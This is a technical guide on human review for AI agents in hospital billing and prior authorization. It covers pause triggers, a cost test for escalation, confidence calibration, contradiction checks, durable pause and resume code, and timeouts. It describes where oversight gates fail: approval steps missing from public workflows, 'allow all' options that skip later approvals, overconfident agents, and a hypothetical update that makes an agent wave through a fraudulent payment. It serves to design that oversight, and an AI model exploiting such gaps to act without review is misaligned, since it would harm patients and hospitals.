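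The software can detect irreversible acts, missing rules and reserved decisions without model judgment, so it should check for these first and pause the case if it finds one, however confident the agent is. The agent may request a pause for other reasons, but it should not be able to cancel one. When rules conflict, the software applies the order of precedence and pauses the case only if that doesn't resolve the conflict.

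The list of irreversible acts needs a minimum dollar amount, because even a $3 write-off is irreversible. The list should also include failures to act. Leaving a denial alone does no harm on day 10, but the hospital loses the money once the appeal window closes on day 60. The workflow should therefore pause when a deadline is approaching and no decision is on record.

Sometimes the lookup returns a rule that doesn't settle the case. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) describes four requests on which all three tested models fell short: two for heart drugs, one for a cell therapy and one for knee injections. In each, the payer's criteria were new, varied among published policies or left much to the insurer's discretion. The rule owner can mark such rules as discretionary so that code pauses the case, without relying on the model to notice the gap.

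### The cost test

Colin Swain of the payments company Bottomline recommends, in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Rules Before They Can Run Payments* (2026), that agents in finance work within policies, thresholds and approvals. The simplest threshold is a dollar amount, but an amount alone ignores how often the agent is wrong and whether a review would help. A better test compares the expected cost of going ahead with the expected cost of pausing. It uses five quantities:

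- p, the chance that the agent's decision is wrong
- r, the share of errors that review corrects
- L, the loss from an uncorrected error
- c, the cost of the review
- d, the cost of the delay

If the agent proceeds, the expected loss is p × L. If the case pauses, review corrects a share r of the errors, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − r) × L, but the hospital also pays c and d. Pausing is cheaper when

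p × (1 − r) × L + c + d < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × r × L > c + d.

The figures below assume r = 0.8 and c + d = $25. They are invented, as are all the dollar amounts and staffing figures in the later worked examples.

| Loss (L) | Chance of error (p) | p × r × L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 5% | $16 | Proceed |
| $400 | 10% | $32 | Pause |
| $20,000 | 2% | $320 | Pause |

The break-even chance of error is (c + d) ÷ (r × L). For the $400 loss it is 7.8%. For the $20,000 loss it is about 0.16%, so skipping the review makes sense only if the agent is wrong less than once in 640 cases. Few hospitals will have enough similar cases to measure an error rate that low. For very large sums, it is more practical to set a fixed dollar limit and pause every case above it.

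The formula leaves out the specialist's mistakes. If specialists turn a share s of correct decisions into equally costly errors, the benefit of review falls to (p × r − (1 − p) × s) × L. This correction matters more as the agent improves. For the $20,000 loss, s = 1% cuts the benefit from $320 to $124, and at s = 2% review does more harm than good.

L may be much less than the value of the claim, because the hospital can often recover some of the money. Suppose an error leads the payer to deny a $1,000 claim, and an appeal costs $100 and succeeds 60% of the time. The expected loss is 0.4 × $1,000 + $100 = $500. At p = 5%, setting L to $1,000 gives $40 and pauses the case, while setting it to $500 gives $20 and lets the case proceed.

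That calculation holds only if the hospital appeals these denials. If staff appeal only half of them, the average loss is $750, the test gives $30 and the case pauses.

L can also exceed the claim's value. A mistaken authorization request can delay an operation, and the claim's value doesn't include the harm to the patient. An agent that misreads a rule may repeat the error on the next 50 claims, which a review of the first could have prevented. For a payer's agent, the right to appeal reduces L very little because so few patients use it. A hospital that doesn't want to price clinical harm can make it a separate trigger that always pauses the case.

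### The reject option and learning to defer

The cost test extends the reject option, which C. K. Chow analyzed in 1970 for pattern recognition programs that could reject an input instead of classifying it. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, t for a rejection and 0 for a right answer, the program should answer only when its most probable answer has at least a 1 − t chance of being right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for AI agents. An agent should escalate when its chance of being right falls below

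1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error).

If a review costs $25 and an error costs $400, the threshold is 93.75%. This cost test assumes that the specialist corrects every error and that the delay costs nothing.

Chow's rule treats every rejection as equally useful, but experts are better at some cases than at others. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues developed in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, accounts for this. Developers train a program on past cases and experts' decisions on them, and it learns to hand over the cases where the expert is more likely than the program to be right.

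This means that r in the cost test varies with the reviewer and the type of error. A nurse might correct 90% of errors about therapy dates but only 20% of errors about billing codes, so a doubtful billing code should go to a coder. Training such a program takes expert decisions on many past cases, and the results go out of date when the staff or the rules change. Measuring r separately for each class of exception gives a hospital part of the benefit with much less work.

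Another approach is to let the model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on predictions such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then asked it to act or escalate. Two models were as likely to act as to escalate at an accuracy of about 55%, while four others were still more likely to escalate than act at 90%. Neither model size nor model family predicted the difference.

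Instructions helped some models more than others. When told that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 63.9% of the time, barely up from 62.0%. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 78.8%. After the researchers trained the model to calculate the expected cost, it made the right choice almost every time when given its accuracy, and about 84% of the time without it. Ordinary code can do the calculation without any training, so the hard part is finding a reliable value for p.

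### Why stated confidence needs calibration

The easiest way to estimate p is to have the model report its confidence. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and their answers were correct 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. On the hardest of a set of lifespan predictions, they reported 34.2% confidence when the true probability was 9.6%. A confidence threshold is therefore least reliable on the difficult cases that most need a specialist.

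ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their confidence with the Brier score. This is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that reports 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. Guessing among four answers with an honest 25% gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer ones. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

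Both tests used single questions, and an agent's confidence can be less reliable after many steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed four models for up to 50 steps. The agents' reported confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and similar tools systematically make agents overconfident.

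*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it. In the paper's experiments, confidence scores were useful for ranking cases by doubt but were too high to use as probabilities.

If an agent overstates its accuracy by five points, a 94% threshold works like an 89% one, according to DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) reaches a similar result for models that hand work to a stronger model partway through an answer, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a smarter routing method.

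A hospital can correct for this by replacing the stated confidence with the error rate it has measured at that level. Suppose specialists have checked 1,000 of the agent's past decisions:

| Confidence the agent stated | Decisions | Errors | Value of p to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 85% to 94% | 250 | 30 | 12% |
| Below 85% | 150 | 45 | 30% |

If an agent reports 98% confidence, the implied error rate p is 2%. For a $1,000 loss, the cost test then gives $16, so the case proceeds. With the measured error rate of 5%, the test gives $40 and the case pauses.

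The sample has to include randomly chosen cases that the agent finished alone. If specialists check only paused cases, nobody learns how often the agent is wrong when it seems sure. The hospital also needs a separate table for each type of case, and new tables each time the model changes.

### Finding contradictions

Comparing structured fields is the easiest way to find a contradiction. Code can check that the patient's date of birth, the side of the body, the procedure code and the dates agree across the order, the authorization and the claim. This check would catch the mismatched knee if both documents stored the side as a field, but an imaging report usually gives the side only in its text.

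Comparing text with fields requires a model. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 8,042 items in 105 hospital notes with the patients' structured records and found that the records did not support 2,195 of them (27%). The best automated system, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, found and correctly labeled 73% to 80% of items under lenient scoring, depending on the type of note. Its most common error was ending its search before it had enough evidence.

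So many mismatches would pause too many cases. If a decision depended on ten such items, each with an independent 27% chance of a mismatch, 96% of cases would contain at least one. The software should therefore compare only facts that could change the decision, such as the therapy dates in the MRI example.

Separate documents can also disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and has a model compare each claim with each document in turn. On 2,293 examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each detected 90% to 92% of the conflicts. Giving a model all the documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because the model tends to merge or overlook contradictory details. The paper also cites a 2025 study by the same first author, in which retrieval returned contradictory evidence for 25% of unambiguous open-domain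 questions.

Models were much worse at acknowledging conflicts when they wrote reports. Liu and colleagues gave three models 100 sets of conflicting passages and asked for a short report on each. About half of the claims in the reports took one side of a dispute, and instructions to acknowledge disagreement made little difference. A hospital shouldn't expect an agent to mention a contradiction while it fills in a form, so the comparison has to be a separate step.

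A newly retrieved document that contradicts older sources may be more current, or it may be irrelevant. *CLEAR* (2026), a system for medical questions, lets new evidence override an existing conclusion only if it is relevant, is of good quality and directly addresses the disagreement. The same criteria can help a specialist decide a paused case.

Conflicting rules are harder to find than to recognize. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, tested models on 302 pairs of sections from a US police department's policies, 26 of which conflicted. Their system recognized 88.5% of the conflicts when given both sections. When it had to find the conflicting section first, it caught 61.5% by comparing two documents exhaustively and 41.8% by searching the library for similar text. That search missed, for example, the conflict between a rule that narcotics officers never wear uniform off duty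 and a rule that officers must wear uniform on extra-duty jobs, because the two share little wording.

A store of payer rules avoids much of this difficulty. Code can use the fields in each rule record to find the rules that apply to the same request, so the model has to judge only those. Staff can run the check whenever they release a rule, before any case depends on it.

A model can miss a conflict that appears only for certain patients, even when it has the right rules side by side. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) studied 12 Chinese guidelines on one class of diabetes drugs. More than 90% of the conflicts arose only in patients who met the conditions of two recommendations at once, such as one for kidney disease and another for low blood pressure. Leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, detected 8% to 18%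 of the conflicts.

Xie and Du then had a model translate each recommendation into conditions and an action. A logic solver checked whether any patient could meet the conditions of two recommendations and receive opposite instructions, which extends the overlap check for a decision table to many rules. This method scored 0.861 on F1, which penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms, while GPT-5 alone scored 0.298. The comparison favors the solver somewhat, because the researchers built the test set from their own system's output and then had experts correct it. The translation was also wrong for about one rule in five, most often because it dropped a condition that appeared only in a section heading.

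False alarms also matter, because each one takes up a specialist's time. The ten open models tested in *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) found between 13% and 56% of the contradictions in contracts, and more than 70% of their alarms were false. Older rule-based tools are no substitute. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) ran two on ten privacy policies, and neither found a true contradiction.

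The software can also ask the model the same question twice. Different answers are a good reason to pause the case, but matching answers are weak evidence that the model is right. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, on 1,664 questions about patients' records, each asked in two wordings. The model got 78 wrong in the first wording, and in 38 pairs exactly one of the two answers was right. So the model was wrong both times on at least 40 of the 78 questions, and comparing its answers would catch those errors only if the two wrong answers differed.

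### When more cases pause than staff can review

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a day, 6% of them pause and each review takes 12 minutes. The specialists need

1,000 × 0.06 × 12 minutes = 720 minutes, or 12 hours a day.

If they have only 10 hours a day, they decide 50 of each day's 60 cases and the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 20 working days, 200 cases are waiting and a new one waits four working days. An urgent request with a 72-hour limit would miss its deadline unless someone moved it ahead.

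Exactly 12 hours of staff time would not be enough either, because cases arrive unevenly and some reviews run long. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average number of cases waiting is

u² ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. The average is about 3 cases when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 18 at 95%. To keep specialists at 80%, the hospital would need 15 hours of their time for 12 hours of reviews.

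A hospital without those hours has to shorten the reviews, pause fewer cases or give the agent less work. Reviews of 10 minutes would fit 60 cases into 10 hours. But if hurried specialists correct only 60% of errors instead of 80%, each review prevents a quarter less loss. It is usually better to drop the least valuable reviews, which the hospital can identify by ranking cases on

(p × r × L − c − d) ÷ minutes of review.

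A review that gains $295 in 12 minutes ranks above one that gains $600 in an hour, because five of the shorter reviews fit in that hour and gain $1,475.

The ranking applies only to cases that the cost test alone has paused. A person must still review cases paused by any other trigger. If those account for 20 of the day's 60 cases, reviewing them takes 4 of the 10 hours, and the other 6 hours are enough for 30 of the remaining 40 cases. The agent can go ahead with the ten lowest-ranked cases, and the log should record lack of capacity as the reason. If the mandatory reviews alone need more than 10 hours, ranking doesn't help and the agent has to take fewer cases.

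The agent's own pause requests also count toward the 6%. An agent that requests a pause whenever it is slightly uncertain can fill the queue with routine cases.

### How often published workflows include a human decision

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) looked for human approval in 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a platform on which users connect AI models to email, databases and other services. Each workflow is a file that lists steps and the connections between them. The researchers followed the paths from each model step to any step, up to six connections away, that acts on an outside service. They counted an approval only if the file had a dedicated human-review step or an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval".

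| Between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| Program logic, such as a condition or format check | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| No control detected | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an outside action detected | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Among the 4,268 workflows in which the model's output could reach an outside service, 167 (3.9%) included an approval. A workflow counted if at least one path had an approval, so some of the 167 may still let the model act alone on other paths. The search could also have missed approvals that authors described in different words.

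The files describe each workflow's design but don't record whether anyone runs it, how many cases it handles or how often a reviewer rejects the model's output. Many public templates may be tutorials or demonstrations, and many production workflows stay private. A person may also have control that the file doesn't show. For example, one workflow in the study saves the model's email replies as drafts, which someone still has to send.

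Many of these workflows also have little need for approval. Tang and colleagues found that writing text, such as emails and marketing posts, was the most common task. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) classified 28% of a larger collection of 10,803 n8n templates as customer operations. The 2.78% is evidence that people who share n8n templates seldom build in an approval, but it is not an estimate of how many hospital agents act without one.

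In one invoice workflow from Tang and colleagues' study, a model reads each invoice, then code repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with earlier records. Only ambiguous invoices wait for a person, who marks them as paid or unpaid or archives them. The code does not fully check the extracted data against the original invoice, so a plausible misreading can still get through.

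## Pausing a case and resuming it safely

After a trigger fires, the workflow has to hold the case, sometimes for days, and then carry out a person's decision exactly once. For example, an order is for the left knee, but the imaging report shows the right. The hospital's software finds the mismatch when the agent is about to send the authorization request, and a nurse has to call the surgeon before anything goes to the payer.

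### The sequence

| Step | What the software does | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | Blocks the request just before it leaves the hospital | The payer receives a request for the wrong knee |
| 2. Save | Writes the draft, the evidence and the reason for the pause to the case record | A restart loses them |
| 3. Notify | Sends the exception owner a link to the case | Nobody knows the case is waiting |
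| 4. Start a timer | Stores the date and time by which someone must decide | The payer's deadline passes without a warning |
| 5. Wait | Ends the running program | The next software release kills the program, and the case with it |
| 6. Accept a decision | Verifies who is deciding and whether they may | Anyone who has the link can approve |
| 7. Run the resume check | Compares the current facts and rules with the saved ones | The agent carries out a decision that no longer fits |
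| 8. Continue | Sends the request once and records the result | The payer receives two requests |

The workflow should pause just before the irreversible act, after the agent has read the chart and drafted the request, so that the nurse can review the finished text. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives a technical reason for the same placement. In OpenAI's agent software, some automatic checks run only on the first or last agent in a chain, so a check meant to cover every action has to be placed next to the tool that performs the action.

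Akka sells software for such waits, and its *How does an agent wait days for a human decision?* lists what a paused run has to keep, including the step where it stopped, the proposed action with its evidence, the policy that required a person, the people who may decide, and the deadlines. The resume check needs all of these, along with the rule versions and the dates used to select them, the agent's software version, and a list of the documents the agent read, so a hospital should save those too.

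The software has to save a case before notifying the nurse, or a nurse who responds quickly could try to open a case that hasn't been stored yet. Even in that order, a crash between the two steps could leave a stored case that nobody has been told about. The usual remedy is to write the case and the unsent notice to the database in one operation, and have a separate program send any notice still marked as unsent. That program may occasionally send a notice twice, which does no harm.

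The timer should be a stored date and time, such as noon on September 10, because a countdown inside a running program disappears when the program stops. For the same reason, no program should keep running while it waits for the nurse. A three-day wait spans several software releases at most organizations, according to Akka, and each release ends whatever was running. Ending the program also saves money. Cloudflare offers an approval step that can wait for months without a running agent, and Classmethod's *I tried implementing Slack approval button waiting with Lambda Durable Functions* describes an AWS service that charges nothing for computing during a wait of up to a year.

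When the nurse answers, the software has to verify the login, confirm that the nurse may decide this type of case, and tie the answer to the exact request on the screen. It can do this last step by storing a fingerprint of the request, which is a short code computed from the text. If anyone edits the text, the code computed from it changes. If the nurse corrects the request before approving it, the agent must send the corrected text.

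The people authorized to decide a case can change while it is paused. Akka fixes the list of approvers when the run pauses, so a later change to permissions cannot add more. But a nurse who was on the list on Monday may have left the hospital by Thursday. It is safer to accept a decision only from someone who still has the authority and who was either on the list at the pause or joined it through a recorded transfer.

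Two people may also answer the same case, or an answer may arrive in the same second that the timer expires. The database should change the case from "waiting" to "decided" only if it is still "waiting". The first answer then counts, and the software notifies the second person that the case has already been decided.

### Restarts, replay and repeated actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a workflow's state. After a crash, the software loads the latest checkpoint and repeats whatever came after it. Other systems use replay, which runs the workflow's code again from the beginning but takes the results of completed steps from a stored log, called a journal, instead of repeating them. Software from the company Restate works this way and records model calls, requests to other systems, and generated times and identifiers. The journal has to include the model's answers because the model might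 answer differently the second time.

Both methods leave a gap between doing something and recording it. Suppose the software sends the knee request, the payer accepts it, and the server fails before saving the payer's reply. After the restart, the record shows no submission, so the workflow sends the request again. The payer may reject the second request as a duplicate or open a second case, which would leave staff with two reference numbers for one operation.

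LangGraph, a widely used library for building agents, makes such repeats more likely unless the developer plans for them. Its workflows consist of steps called nodes, and LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that a paused node restarts from its first line when the answer arrives. If a node faxes records to the payer and then asks for approval, it sends the fax again after the approval. LangChain recommends putting outside actions after the pause or in a separate node, and making any action before the pause idempotent.

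An idempotent request takes effect only once, however many times the software sends it. Setting a case's status to "waiting" is naturally idempotent, while adding a line to a log or submitting a claim is not. Software can make a submission safe to repeat by giving it a fixed key:

```
def submit_once(case, request):
    key = case.id + "/submit/" + request.number
    entry = log.get_or_create(key)
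    if entry.result is not None:
        return entry.result              # finished earlier
    if entry.existed_before:             # started, outcome unknown
        answer = payer.look_up(key)
        if answer == "cannot tell":
            return pause(case, "Payer may already have this request")
        if answer != "not received":
            return log.save_result(key, answer)
    result = payer.send(request, reference=key)
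    return log.save_result(key, result)
```

On the first run, the log has no entry for the key, so the function creates one and sends the request. If the server fails before saving the reply, the second run finds an entry without a result and queries the payer for a request with that reference. If the payer has the request, it returns the status, and the function saves it without sending the request again. If the server failed before sending the request, the payer has no record of it, and the function sends it.

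The key must be the same after a restart, so the software cannot generate a random one each time. The key also cannot be the case number alone, because that would block a legitimate second request after a correction. Here `request.number` increases only when someone approves a new version.

The payer's answer is the weak part of this design. Some payers cannot search by the hospital's reference, and a fax line provides no way to check at all. In those cases, the function pauses and a person phones the payer. A payer may also need a few minutes to register a new request, so the software should wait before accepting "not received" as the answer. Only one program at a time may work on a case, because a second program could look up the request while the first is still sending it.

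### What current tools store and what they leave to the developer

In LangGraph, a developer calls the `interrupt` function wherever the workflow should pause. A checkpointer saves the state under a thread ID, and the workflow then waits indefinitely. Many examples in LangChain's guide keep the state in memory, where a restart would erase it, so the guide calls for a durable checkpointer in production. Resuming with the wrong thread ID starts a new thread with an empty state and leaves the original case waiting.

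When a node contains several questions, LangGraph can also assign answers to the wrong ones, because it matches them by order. Suppose the first question is which knee is correct and the second is whether to submit. If a change in the record makes the code skip the first question on resuming, LangGraph uses the answer about the knee for the question about submitting. Putting each question in its own node avoids this.

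Temporal, which runs long workflows for business software, delivers a person's decision to a waiting workflow as a message called a signal. In its *Approval Pattern*, the signal contains the approver's name, the decision, comments and the time, and the workflow waits until the signal arrives or a timeout expires. Another version emails a manager after the first timeout, waits 24 more hours and then rejects the request automatically.

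These are teaching samples, and a hospital would have to tighten them. The approver's name is text that the sender supplies, so the developer has to verify it before sending the signal. The sample for several levels of approval stops only when a decision is exactly "REJECTED", so it would treat "ESCALATED" or a misspelled rejection as approval and move the case to the next level. Code for irreversible actions should continue only on an exact approval.

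AWS Step Functions pauses a workflow by issuing a task token, a random string that another program must return before the workflow continues. According to AWS's *Discover service integration patterns in Step Functions*, a task can wait until the workflow reaches its one-year limit. The developer can set a shorter limit called a heartbeat, ten minutes in the guide's example, after which the task fails with a timeout error. A program can restart the heartbeat period by reporting progress, as AWS's *send-task-heartbeat* describes. A nurse on the phone to a surgeon can't send those reports, so the limit for a human review has to match the time the review is allowed to take.

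Anyone who can return the token can release the case, so the hospital should keep the token on its own server instead of putting it in an emailed link, and return it only after the specialist has logged in and decided. If a task times out, Step Functions generates a new token, so the software also has to update the case that the specialist opens.

The agent kits from OpenAI and Anthropic can pause a run when the model tries to use a tool. In OpenAI's kit, the developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model tries to use it, the run ends and returns a list of pending approvals and a state. The developer stores the state and later loads it to continue the same run. *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the kit, explains that the state includes approvals, tool inputs and any information the application passed to the agent, and advises developers to keep secrets out of that information. In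 a hospital, the state will probably contain patient data, so it needs the same protection as the patient's chart.

Anthropic's kit calls a function the developer wrote and waits for it to return "allow" or "deny". *Handle approvals and user input* explains that this wait can last indefinitely, but the program must keep running. For a long wait, the developer can return "defer", which lets the program exit and resume later from the saved session.

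Both kits let an approver skip later approvals, which suits coding better than payments. In OpenAI's kit, the approver can allow every later use of a tool in the same run, and the stored state preserves that choice. Anthropic's kit can write a rule to a settings file so that future sessions skip the question. A biller who chose either option while approving a $300 write-off could unknowingly approve a $30,000 one. A hospital should disable these options for irreversible acts.

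Anthropic also runs agents on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, a developer can require approval each time one of these agents uses a tool, unless it is a custom tool that runs in the customer's application. A hospital's connection to a payer could well be such a tool, and the hospital would then have to build its own approval step.

| Tool | What it stores | Limit on the wait | What the developer must still build |
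|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph interrupts | The workflow's state, under a thread ID | None | Durable database, notice, timer, login check |
| Temporal signals | A history of completed steps and the signals received | Set in the workflow's code | Notice, login check, the outcome after a timeout |
| AWS Step Functions callbacks | The workflow's position and data | One year, or a shorter limit | Notice, the screen for deciding, login check, the outcome after a timeout |
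| OpenAI approvals | A state that the developer has to save | None | Storage, notice, timer, login check |
| Anthropic approvals | The session, if the developer defers the call | None | Notice, timer, login check, a gate for custom tools on hosted agents |

Developers can combine these tools. For example, Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* runs an OpenAI agent inside a Temporal workflow, which adds a stored history and timers. Whichever tools it uses, the hospital still has to write the resume check, which depends on payer rules and patient facts, and prevent duplicate submissions to outside systems.

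### When the payer puts the request on hold

A request can also wait at the payer. X12, which maintains the standard US formats for insurance transactions, defines the 278 message for authorization requests and responses. The response includes a code for the payer's action, such as A1 for a full approval, A3 for a refusal and A4 for "pended". The payer has received a pended request but has not decided it yet, and may need a nurse's review or more records.

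HL7's Da Vinci guide to Prior Authorization Support uses the same codes in FHIR. The payer returns a record called a ClaimResponse, in which each requested service has its own review code, so the payer might approve the knee operation at once and pend the brace. The hospital's software gets the final answer by subscribing to updates or by asking again later. Claims have a separate set of codes in X12's 277 message, one of which means the payer is waiting for information it requested from the provider.

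| | Pended at the payer | Paused at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Where the request is | With the payer | Usually not yet sent |
| Who decides | The payer's staff | The hospital's specialist |
| Whose clock runs | The payer's time limit for a decision | The hospital's own deadline; the payer's has not started |
| What ends the wait | The payer's decision | A specialist's decision and a successful resume check |

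An agent may mistake the payer's prompt reply to a pended request for an approval because the message arrived without an error. It may also notice that no decision has come and submit the request again. `submit_once` prevents this resubmission by counting "pended" as received. To prevent the false approval, the gate that lets staff schedule the operation should accept only an approval code for that service.

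A case can be pended by the payer and paused by the hospital at the same time. Suppose the payer pends the request and asks for the imaging report, and the hospital's workflow then pauses because the report names a different knee from the request. The case record needs a status field for each state. With only one field, "pending" could mean that the hospital is waiting for the payer, when the payer is waiting for the hospital. A pended response is not a decision, so the payer's time limit generally keeps running, although some programs let the payer extend it.

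### When the agent's software changes during the wait

An update can corrupt a case without causing an error. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a fraud-checking agent. A tool rates a transaction 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is highly suspicious. Before the model reads the result, the company releases a version that uses a scale from 0 to 100. The agent resumes with the stored 8 and the new tool description, interprets the score as 8 out of 100, which is nearly clean, and lets the payment through. The software doesn't crash, and the decision looks reasonable in the log.

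A paused case's history may include a value such as 8, stored in a database, but the code that defines what the 8 means can be replaced at any time, so the value may be misread when the case resumes. Changes to prompts and output formats can cause the same problem. An update can also remove a tool that the history mentions, or change a policy so that an earlier approval seems to cover something the approver never considered.

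Van Dongen and Guardiani propose making every release a complete, immutable snapshot of the code, prompts, tool descriptions and model settings. They also propose that every run finish on the release where it started, while new cases go to the latest one. Restate, the company they write for, sells infrastructure that does this. The infrastructure also stops a run with an error if the replayed steps conflict with the journal. That check may not help in the fraud example, where the steps could stay the same and only the meaning of a number changed, so keeping the run on its original release matters more.

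The piece rejects two alternatives. The first is to add branches for old versions to the code, as developers of ordinary software often do, but an agent chooses its next step as it goes, so there are few fixed places to put a branch. The second is to split the work into short tasks, but the next task still has to interpret the history. This objection is weaker for a hospital with a good case record, because a newer version can correctly read an entry such as "risk 8 on a scale from 0 to 10".

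Keeping old releases also has drawbacks, as van Dongen and Guardiani acknowledge. An unused release costs almost nothing on some cloud services but occupies servers elsewhere, and it needs security patches everywhere. An old release can also contain the bug that the new one fixes. Restate therefore lets staff move a waiting case to a new release, or cancel and restart it. A hospital may have to do one or the other when its supplier retires the model or a payer closes an old interface.

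In healthcare, if the payer's criteria are in the agent's prompt, a paused case that stays on its old release also stays on the old criteria. A request that waited from December to January would then follow December's rules, even though nobody decided that it should. The criteria should therefore stay in the versioned rule source, outside the release. The hospital can then keep a paused case on the same software and still look up the right rule when the case resumes.

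Restate's account includes no measurements of how often updates damage waiting cases. A hospital can test its own risk with little effort by pausing a few sample cases, installing the next release, resuming them and comparing their results with those of cases that never paused.

### When the rules or the facts change during the wait

The resume check runs after the specialist has decided and immediately before the agent acts. It determines which version of each rule now applies. As a simple policy, the hospital can either keep the version it used when the case paused or evaluate the case again under the newest one.

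When a case resumes, the better policy is to query the rule source again with the date that governs the case, and let that date determine which version applies. Keeping the old version is predictable, since the specialist's decision stays valid and nobody has to read the case twice, but the payer will apply the rule that governs the request, whatever version the hospital saved. Evaluating every case under the newest version gives old appeals the wrong criteria.

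A pause can change that date. Suppose the knee request pauses on December 29, the payer's new criteria take effect on January 1, and the nurse reaches the surgeon on January 2. If the payer goes by the date of the request, the request now has to meet the new criteria, though it would have fallen under the old ones if sent in December. The software can detect this in advance because the rule source contains the January version with its effective date. It should include the coming change in the notice to the owner and, if the new criteria are stricter, set the timer for December 31.

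| Change during the wait | What applies | What the workflow does |
|---|---|---|
| New criteria take effect before the hospital sends the request | The new criteria, if the payer goes by the request date | Runs the gate again; returns the case to the specialist if the result differs |
| New criteria take effect while an appeal waits | The criteria in force on the date the appeal concerns | Continues |
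| The payer corrects the old criteria retroactively | The corrected version for the original date | Returns the appeal to the specialist with the correction |
| The hospital lowers a manager's write-off limit | The limit in force when the manager decides | Sends the case to someone with a higher limit, unless the manager had already decided |
| A new imaging report arrives | The specialist's judgment on the full evidence | Returns the case with the new report marked |
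| The patient changes insurer | The new insurer's rules | Closes the request and opens a new case |

The software should check separately whether the facts have changed. It should confirm that the patient is still covered, that the operation is still on the schedule and that nobody has already sent the request by hand. It should also compare the documents the agent read with the current chart. Ideally, code detects new or edited documents and the model reads only those. If the model rereads the whole chart, it may interpret an unchanged note differently and report a change that never happened.

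If the software returned the case after every change, the case might never finish. Charts change daily, and most additions have nothing to do with the knee. The software can continue if the rules give the same result and the change affects nothing the specialist relied on, which is another reason to record the documents behind each decision. When it does return a case, it should first show the nurse what changed, so that they can confirm the decision in a minute instead of repeating the review.

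A change could still arrive between the check and the submission, so the software should run both in the same step, with no wait between them. It should also save a version number with the case record and cancel the submission if the number has changed since the check. If the submission fails and the software tries again an hour later, it has to repeat the check.

### When nobody answers

Every pause needs a planned outcome if time runs out. A system without one accumulates what Akka calls "a backlog nobody owns". Before the time runs out, the software can send reminders and move the case to the deputy or the next person in the escalation chain. The outcome after the last time limit depends on the action that was paused.

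Developers often treat a timed-out review as a choice between automatic approval and automatic rejection. Agno, another agent kit, lets them set a policy that resolves the request when the deadline passes, according to its *Timeout* documentation. For security work, OpenAI advises that software "fail closed", meaning it should block the action if the review times out. That is right for an agent requesting a change to a production server, because leaving the server alone is normally safe.

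In healthcare payment, blocking an action is not always safe, because an appeal lapses if nobody files it in time. The automatic outcome should therefore be whichever keeps the most options open, whether or not it is a rejection.

| Paused act | Outcome when the last limit passes |
|---|---|
| Write off a $20,000 balance | Leave the balance open and alert the finance director |
| Send a request with contradictory facts | Do not send it; tell the surgeon that the operation date is at risk |
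| File an appeal that is almost due | File a short appeal in a form that the denials manager approved in advance, if the payer accepts further records later |
| Deny care on medical grounds, at a payer | Do not deny; find another clinician before the legal limit |
| Correct a spelling mistake on a $40 claim | Send the correction and log that nobody reviewed it |

For the short appeal in the third row, a named person has already approved the form and the conditions for sending it. The software only applies that decision, so it does not treat silence as approval.

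A workflow should never treat silence as approval for a high-cost action, because silence doesn't show whether the action is right. Suppose a hospital pauses 200 write-offs of $20,000 each in a year, and the agent is wrong about 2% of them, or four. Without review, those errors would cost $80,000. If specialists review every case and correct 80% of the errors, the expected loss falls to $16,000. Now suppose a quarter of the pauses expire and the software writes off those balances anyway. On average, one of the four errors gets no review and costs $20,000. The other three are reviewed and have an expected cost of $12,000, so the total expected loss doubles to $32,000.

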